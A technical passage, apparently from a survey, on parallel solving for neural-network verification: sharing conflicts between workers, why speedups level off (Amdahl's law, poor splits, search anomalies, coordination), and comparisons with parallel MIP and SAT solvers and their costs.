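Workers that solve parts of the same query could exchange conflicts too, but each conflict must include the assumptions behind it. Suppose one worker has the part where neuron 8 is active and finds that neurons 3 and 5 can't both be active there. It can safely send the others the conflict {8 active, 3 active, 5 active}, but this doesn't help a worker whose part has neuron 8 inactive. If the proof never used the phase of neuron 8, the first worker can instead send {3 active, 5 active}, which is valid for all workers.

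With input splitting, the assumption is a range of inputs instead of a phase. In the original toy network with the forbidden condition y ≤ −3, one worker could get the inputs with x₁ ≤ 0 and another those with x₁ ≥ 0. In the first half, x₁ + x₂ is at most 2, so y is at least −2 whenever a is active, and the first worker finds the conflict {a active}. In the second half, the input (2, 2) makes a active and gives y = −4. The second worker would miss this violation if it used the first one's conflict.

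The first worker can still pass its conflict on to smaller parts of its own half, since these are refinements. This suits Split-and-Conquer, because when a solver call times out, the new parts can inherit its conflicts, and different workers can then solve those parts without further communication. Elsaleh and colleagues' input-splitting procedure also passes conflicts from a query to its parts but never between the parts, although it solves the parts one after another.

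### Verifiers that exchange conflicts

PICID has a parallel mode based on Split-and-Conquer, but its workers don't exchange conflicts. On the UNSAT queries that every method solved, PICID with 16 cores was only 1.5 to 2.2 times as fast as without parallel workers. The proofs also took longer to check, with the average rising from 114 to 288 seconds for the ACAS Xu queries in this set. Isac and colleagues suspect this is because each worker writes its own part of the proof. They plan to let workers share conflicts, which could avoid proving similar facts more than once.

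*DeepCDCL* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a verifier of the same name that already has a common pool of conflicts. Its solver threads put the paths they have closed into another pool, and separate analyser threads try to shorten them. An analyser lets each phase constraint on a path be violated by some amount, minimises the total violation, and then enforces the constraint that was violated the most. It repeats this until the enforced constraints have no solution, and the corresponding phases form the conflict. The analysis can take a long time, so the solver threads continue without waiting and collect any new conflicts at the start of each search step.

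Liu and colleagues compared DeepCDCL with Marabou, giving each 20 threads. DeepCDCL used ten threads to search and ten to analyse conflicts. It solved 47 more UNSAT and two more SAT queries than Marabou, apparently on ACAS Xu. On 470 MNIST queries, it solved four more UNSAT but six fewer SAT. Liu and colleagues attribute the weaker SAT results to DeepCDCL's threads staying in a branch that has no violation until they prove it UNSAT, while Marabou's threads explore more widely.

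In one MNIST query, Marabou examined 179 subproblems and DeepCDCL only 17. DeepCDCL first learned that neuron a could not be active, and then that b could not be active when a was inactive. Both therefore had to be inactive, and the resulting bounds showed that c did too. Another conflict ruled out a and c both being inactive, so the query was UNSAT.

The example shows how short conflicts can shrink a tree. The experiment doesn't measure the benefit of exchanging them, because DeepCDCL also simplified Marabou's data structures and limited the number of input splits. A fairer test would run DeepCDCL with and without the common pool.

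VeriStable, the verifier in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024), exchanges conflicts in rounds. In each round, it selects up to n open subproblems and processes them in parallel, extending each branch by at most one split. When all of them finish, it adds their conflicts to a common set for the next round. The subproblems take roughly equal time because each involves only one step, so workers spend little time waiting for one another. However, a conflict found early in a round can't help the other workers until the next round.

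VeriStable also restarts its search from time to time, discarding the tree but keeping the conflicts. After a restart, even a conflict that lists a whole path can be useful, because the new tree may split on neurons in a different order. VeriStable adds these restarts to the conflict learning of its predecessor NeuralSAT, which is described in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023). VeriStable solved 12 times as many problems as NeuralSAT, but the faster exchange of conflicts accounts for only part of this gain. The rest comes from parallel search, restarts and a method for settling more neurons without splits.

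## Why adding workers stops helping

Parallel search rarely speeds up in proportion to the number of workers. gg-Marabou's running times on ACAS Xu levelled off after somewhat more than a hundred workers, but they don't show which of several possible causes was responsible. The same causes affect solvers for Boolean satisfiability and mixed-integer programming, which researchers have run on thousands of cores.

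### Serial work

Some steps keep one worker busy while the others wait. A verifier has to load the network, preprocess the query and bound the root before there is anything to share out. If these steps take a fraction s of the one-worker time and the rest divides perfectly among p workers, the speedup is

1 / (s + (1 − s)/p).

This is Amdahl's law, which also gave the limit for portfolios with a start-up cost. Suppose a query takes 200 seconds on one worker and 10 of those seconds are serial work, so s is 5%. The speedup is 10.3 with 20 workers, 16.8 with 100 and 19.6 with 1,000, and it stays below 20 however many workers are added.

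Harder queries have a higher limit. If a query needs the same 10 serial seconds but takes 20,000 seconds in all, s is 0.05% and 1,000 workers give a speedup of 667.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *N2N*, measured how mixed-integer programming scales. Their program, N2N, distributes branch-and-bound subproblems among copies of SCIP, an open-source solver. They used 50 problems that had taken single-threaded SCIP between one and 24 hours to solve. The table also gives the serial share that would produce each speedup under Amdahl's law.

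| Processes | Speedup, first cluster | Implied serial share | Speedup, second cluster | Implied serial share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.6 | 5.5% | 7.9 | 11.8% |
| 200 | 19.4 | 4.7% | 12.4 | 7.6% |
| 1,000 | 22.5 | 4.3% | 12.7 | 7.8% |

The first cluster behaved roughly as if 5% of the work were serial. The true share could be quite different, because N2N also uses search methods that a single copy of SCIP does not, and leaves some processes inactive when memory is short.

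### Splits that don't divide the work

Wu and colleagues found that a subproblem in Marabou often took about as long to solve as the query it came from. Dividing the search therefore created extra work, which Amdahl's law does not account for.

In a simple model, each split produces two subproblems, and each takes a fraction b of its parent's solving time. After d levels of splitting there are p = 2^d subproblems, one for each worker, and each takes b^d times as long as the original query. The speedup is therefore b^(−d), while total CPU time is multiplied by (2b)^d.

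| b | Speedup, 8 workers | Speedup, 1,024 workers | CPU time with 1,024 workers, relative to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 1,024 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 4.6 | 165 | 6.2 |
| 0.7 | 2.9 | 35 | 29 |
| 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 357 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,024 |

The model assumes that both halves are equally hard, b is the same at every level, splitting takes no time and the answer is UNSAT. If the splits are the ones a single solver would have made, the workers take over branches of its tree, and b is 0.5. A larger b means that the splits are worse than the solver's own, or that each part repeats some work, such as preprocessing.

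nnenum's UNSAT run fits a b close to 0.5, since doubling the number of cores roughly halved the time until all physical cores were busy. Marabou's speedups of 3.0 to 4.5 with eight workers correspond to a b between 0.69 and 0.61. If b stayed the same, 1,024 workers would give a speedup of somewhere between 39 and 150. This is a rough extrapolation, because uneven parts and timeouts also affected those runs. Input splitting on the MNIST queries, where eight cores solved fewer queries than one, suggests a b of about 1 or more.

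For any constant b, the model predicts a straight line when running time is plotted against number of workers on logarithmic scales. gg-Marabou's curve was straight up to about a hundred workers and then flattened. Poor splits can make the line less steep, but a constant b can't explain the flattening.

### Ten more neurons

Even perfect efficiency buys surprisingly little if the search tree grows exponentially. Suppose each further unstable neuron doubles the tree. A query with k more unstable neurons then takes 2^k times as long, and p workers can make up for at most

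k = log₂ p

of them. For 1,000 workers, k is about 10. Koch, Ralphs and Shinano (2012) asked in the title of a paper, *Could We Use a Million Cores to Solve an Integer Program?*, and by this formula a million perfectly efficient cores would pay for 20 neurons. With the speedup of 22.5 that N2N achieved, 1,000 processes would pay for four or five.

Real trees often grow more slowly. If each neuron made the tree only 10% larger, 1,000 workers could handle 72 more neurons in the same time. But the gain would still be logarithmic, since each tenfold increase in workers would add 24 neurons.

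A tighter bound can speed up the search much more than extra workers can, because it removes whole subtrees. Take a complete tree with 20 levels of splits and about a million leaves. If a tighter bound closes every subproblem after 10 levels, only 1,024 leaves remain. Even if each bounding call takes ten times as long, a single worker finishes about 100 times sooner. With the same tenfold slowdown, a bound that saves only one level halves the tree but makes the search take five times as long.

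A solver can tighten its bounds by adding cutting planes, which are extra constraints that exclude impossible combinations of values. Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe an extension of α,β-CROWN that derives these constraints from the search tree. The constraints tighten the bounds at the root, so the solver needs fewer levels of splits.

Experience with very large searches supports improving algorithms before adding workers. Shinano, Achterberg and colleagues (2020) solved 21 previously unsolved mixed-integer problems in *Solving Previously Unsolved MIP Instances with ParaSCIP on Supercomputers*. The largest, rmine10, took about 75 days on up to 80,000 cores, or 5,660 years of CPU time. After the first of 48 runs, the best solution was within 0.15% of the proven bound, and the other 47 runs went towards closing that gap.

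Shinano and colleagues argue that even a linear speedup does little to make an NP-hard problem solvable, and that the changes to the algorithm that come with running in parallel help more. ParaSCIP, for example, simplifies each subproblem from scratch when sending it to another worker, which ordinary SCIP doesn't do within its search tree.

### Lucky and unlucky searches

Extra workers can change the total amount of work as well as divide it, as nnenum's times on SAT queries showed. Suppose a worker needs one second to split a subproblem, bound both halves and look for a violation in them. Workers take the deepest open subproblems first and break ties by lowest bound, as in Olive's greedy version. In both trees below, the root splits into A and B, and A has the lower bound.

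In the first tree, A contains no violation and needs 31 splits to close. B contains a violation that appears as soon as a worker splits B. A lone worker takes 33 seconds to split the root, work through A and then split B. Two workers split A and B at the same time and finish after 2 seconds.

In the second tree, the violation is in A. Splitting A leaves one open half, A1, and splitting A1 reveals the violation. A single worker therefore needs 3 seconds.

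A second worker makes this search slower. While the first worker splits A, the second splits B, leaving two open halves of B at the same depth as A1 but with bounds lower than A1's. Both workers continue with these halves. Each half needs 15 splits, and all the new subproblems are deeper than A1, so the workers return to A1 only 15 seconds later. A third worker would have taken A1 immediately.

| Tree | One worker (s) | Two workers (s) | Three workers (s) |
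|---|---|---|---|
| Violation in B | 33 | 2 | 2 |
| Violation in A | 3 | 18 | 3 |

Lai and Sahni (1984), in *Anomalies In Parallel Branch-and-Bound Algorithms*, proved that both effects can be arbitrarily large in optimisation. For any two numbers of processors and any chosen factor, some problems run slower by that factor on the larger number, and others run faster by that factor. Their slowdown has the same cause as the one above: an extra processor opens a promising branch, and the others move to it.

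They also simulated 205 problems to see how often this happens. Six of the 60 larger knapsack problems (choosing the most valuable set of objects within a weight limit) behaved anomalously when the number of processors doubled. None of the 100 smaller knapsack problems or the 45 travelling-salesperson problems did. The most extreme case needed 7,510 rounds with one processor, 513 with two and 3,346 with four.

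Anomalies may be more common on SAT queries than these numbers suggest. In *How to Cope with Anomalies in Parallel Approximate Branch-and-Bound Algorithms* (1984), Li and Wah found them infrequent in searches for an exact optimum but frequent in searches that accept an approximate one. A SAT query resembles the second kind because finding any violation answers it.

Speedups are steadier on UNSAT queries, for a reason given by Lai and Sahni. Suppose the tree contains m subproblems that bounding can't close, and that the choice of split depends only on the subproblem. Every search then has to split all m. One worker needs m rounds. With p workers, each round splits at least one and at most p of these subproblems, so the search takes between m/p and m rounds. Counted in rounds, p workers are therefore never slower than one and at most p times faster.

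Lai and Sahni need a further assumption for optimisation, because the best solution found so far affects which subproblems a solver discards. The assumption is unnecessary in verification because the forbidden condition is fixed from the start.

UNSAT queries can still vary if the splits depend on the course of the search, as they do with Marabou's time limits or shared conflicts. Heuristics that learn from earlier splits, such as pseudo-impact, have the same effect because two workers with different histories may split the same subproblem on different neurons.

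### Starting, coordinating and repeating work

Most workers are idle until there are enough subproblems. If every split takes τ seconds and produces two subproblems, at least τ log₂ p seconds pass before p workers are busy. With 1,024 workers and 5 seconds per split, this takes 50 seconds, during which the workers are idle for 90% of their combined time.

ParaSCIP can use this phase for a race in which every worker starts on the whole problem with different settings. After a set time, it picks a winner based on its bound and its number of open subproblems, distributes the winner's subproblems among the workers and discards the other search trees. Marabou has separate modes for running a portfolio and for splitting, so combining them in a similar way might suit it.

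Workers become idle again at the end, when a few hold large subtrees and the rest finish tiny ones. Each worker sends a message when it finishes, and according to Shinano and colleagues, these messages can congest the network so badly that the coordinator cannot collect new work.

A coordinator also limits the number of workers during the main part of the search. If it needs m seconds to handle a message and every worker sends one every τ seconds, it can serve at most τ/m workers. At 1 millisecond per message and one message per worker per second, the limit is 1,000 workers. For 80,000 workers, the interval would have to be at least 80 seconds. ParaSCIP lengthens the interval on large machines, so its coordinator decides with slightly outdated information.

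These measures worked well on rmine10. Idle time was below 2% in many of the runs, and the highest, 27.5%, came from a run that a hardware error cut short. But low idle time doesn't prove high efficiency. In the unlucky search above, both workers were busy for 15 seconds in a branch that a single worker would never have entered.

Workers that share a machine can also slow one another down by competing for cache, the small, fast memory next to the processor. In *Cache Performance Study of Portfolio-Based Parallel CDCL SAT Solvers*, Asín, Olate and Ferres (2013) identified this competition as a main cause of poor scaling.

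Adding workers can also exhaust ordinary memory, just as GPU memory limits the size of a batch. On the second cluster in the N2N experiment, SCIP solved 46 of the 50 problems with one thread, but ParaSCIP solved 42 with 1,000 processes. N2N, which activates fewer workers when memory is short, solved 47, so a lack of memory may partly explain ParaSCIP's result.

Repeated work also limits the speedup. If timed-out solver calls take up a share w of all CPU time, p workers can give a speedup of at most (1 − w)p. In the earlier example with 21 Marabou calls, w was 17% or 69%, depending on how quickly the last parts closed, so 1,000 workers with no other losses would give speedups of 830 or 310. If w stays constant as workers are added, this loss reduces the speedup by the same proportion at every worker count and doesn't flatten the curve.

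### Learning the same thing many times

Workers that don't share the facts they derive face a limit like Amdahl's, even if none of them is ever idle. If a single worker would spend 10% of its time deriving facts that every branch needs, and 100 workers each derive those facts separately, the speedup is at most 9.2, the same as if 10% of the work were serial.

This may partly explain why PICID, whose workers don't exchange conflicts, was only 1.5 to 2.2 times as fast with 16 cores. In the splitting model, these speedups correspond to b values of 0.90 to 0.82. We can't tell from running times alone how much lost learning and poor splits each limited the speedup.

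SAT solvers have shared learned clauses, their counterpart to conflicts, on a much larger scale. *Scalable SAT Solving in the Cloud* (2022) presents Mallob, which runs many solvers on the same formula and has them share clauses at regular intervals. The experiment ran Mallob on 80 formulas with a limit of 300 seconds each. The baseline was Lingeling, the sequential solver that Mallob runs on each core, with a limit of 50,000 seconds.

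| Cores | Formulas solved | Median speedup | Median speedup per core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 35 | 4.8 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 44 | 13.0 | 0.32 |
| 160 | 52 | 28.4 | 0.18 |
| 640 | 60 | 53.8 | 0.08 |
| 2,560 | 65 | 81.6 | 0.03 |

Each median covers only the formulas Mallob solved with that number of cores, so the rows describe slightly different sets of formulas. Mallob's median speedup on 2,560 cores was only 26 when compared with Kissat, a faster sequential solver.

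The solver used the cores more efficiently on harder formulas. The median speedup was 363 on the 25 formulas that took Lingeling at least 2,560 seconds. Over all 65 formulas, the median speedup was 81.6, while the ratio of total times was 308. *A Review of Literature on Parallel Constraint Solving* (2018) describes a similar gap in an earlier experiment on up to 2,048 cores, where the mean speedup sometimes exceeded the number of cores but the median did not.

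Sharing too few clauses clearly hurt Mallob's performance. In one test on 2,560 cores, it solved 64 formulas when the volume of shared clauses could grow in proportion to the number of workers, but 59 when each exchange was limited to fewer than 1,500 numbers in total. A slightly reduced volume gave the best time score, so sharing as much as possible isn't necessarily best.

Network verifiers could probably share conflicts more freely than SAT solvers without slowing down much, because bounding a subproblem usually takes far longer than a step in a SAT solver. Whether sharing would help is less certain, since stored conflicts rarely led to inferences in the experiments by Elsaleh and colleagues.

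### What a shorter wait costs

A query that takes T hours on one worker uses T/E worker-hours at efficiency E. Halving that time takes 2/E workers. The table assumes a query that takes 100 hours on one worker and an invented price of 5 cents per worker-hour.

| Efficiency | Workers | Wait (hours) | Worker-hours | Cost | Extra cost per hour saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 100 | 100 | $5 | – |
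| 50% | 4 | 50 | 200 | $10 | $0.10 |
| 5% | 40 | 50 | 2,000 | $100 | $1.90 |

The last workers added contribute little, which overall efficiency does not show. N2N's average time on the first cluster fell from 39,176 seconds with one thread to 2,516 with 100 processes, 2,016 with 200 and 1,739 with 1,000. The following costs use the same price and treat these averages as the times for one typical problem.

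| Increase in processes | Time saved | Extra process-hours | Extra cost per hour saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 10.2 hours | 59 | $0.29 |
| 100 to 200 | 8.3 minutes | 42 | $15 |
| 200 to 1,000 | 4.6 minutes | 371 | $242 |

With many queries to solve, it is usually more efficient to give each one few workers. *Scalable SAT Solving in the Cloud* reports a two-hour test on 400 formulas with 2,560 cores. Running 400 copies of Kissat, one per formula, solved only one formula fewer than Mallob's stand-alone parallel solver with an ideal schedule.

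Mallob did best when it worked on many formulas at once and gave the remaining ones more cores as others finished, which raised the average from 7 to 24 cores per formula. It solved 299 formulas in 4,378 core-hours, while the ideal schedule solved 295 in 8,102. A team with hundreds of verification queries could use the same approach, starting with one worker per query and splitting only the ones still unsolved.

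### Which limits better software could remove

Several of the measured limits come from how a particular program is written. N2N and ParaSCIP both run SCIP, but with 1,000 processes on one cluster, N2N's speedup was 22.5 and ParaSCIP's was 11.4. While testing an older parallel SAT solver, Mallob's developers found that each of its threads could spend more than 10% of its time checking the clock. They fixed this before comparing the solver with Mallob.

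The difference between N2N and ParaSCIP was also large in deterministic mode, which helps with debugging by making every run follow the same course. On ten problems, ParaSCIP's speedup fell from 1.71 with 100 processes to 0.77 with 1,000, which is slower than a single thread. Wang and colleagues suspect that the cause is the token mechanism ParaSCIP uses to keep events in order.

N2N instead lets workers solve a fixed number of upcoming tasks independently and then merges the results in order. Its speedup with 1,000 processes was still only 2.48, and the fixed number of tasks limits how many workers can be busy at once.

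Adding workers can also help less when the underlying solver is already efficient. Wang and colleagues also combined N2N with HiGHS, another open-source solver, and 1,000 processes gave a speedup of only 4.4. This was partly because N2N had to turn off HiGHS's simplification of subproblems. But HiGHS was also much faster than SCIP on one thread, and its trees had only about a quarter as many nodes to share among the processes.

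Verifiers with tight bounds are also likely to have too few subproblems to keep extra workers busy, especially on GPUs. If a solver bounds 4,096 subproblems at a time and needs 10,000 in total, there is very little work for a second GPU. In that case, a low speedup is not a reason to prefer a weaker solver that scales better.

The longest path through a search tree limits the speedup from adding workers, however fast they communicate. In simulations by Lai and Sahni, the smaller knapsack problems took an average of 363 rounds with one processor and 50 with 128, and using more than 128 made no difference. These problems have 50 objects, and the tree decides on one object per level, so reaching a complete solution takes about 50 successive steps. Shortening this path would require a different algorithm.

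Proofs that rely on learned facts can have a similar limit, because each fact may depend on earlier ones. *A Review of Literature on Parallel Constraint Solving* discusses research concluding that parallel SAT solvers can't produce their usual proofs with a high degree of parallelism. This conclusion assumes that these proofs resemble those of sequential solvers. It may not apply when the problem is satisfiable or when the search divides the problem. Among network verifiers, it is therefore most relevant to those that learn conflicts.

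The most general limit on the benefit of adding workers is the exponential growth of solving time in the worst case. One worker can simulate p workers by doing their steps in turn, which takes at most about p times as long. So if a polynomial number of workers could answer every verification query in polynomial time, one worker could too, which is unlikely because verification is NP-complete. This argument covers only the worst case, so adding workers may still greatly speed up particular queries.
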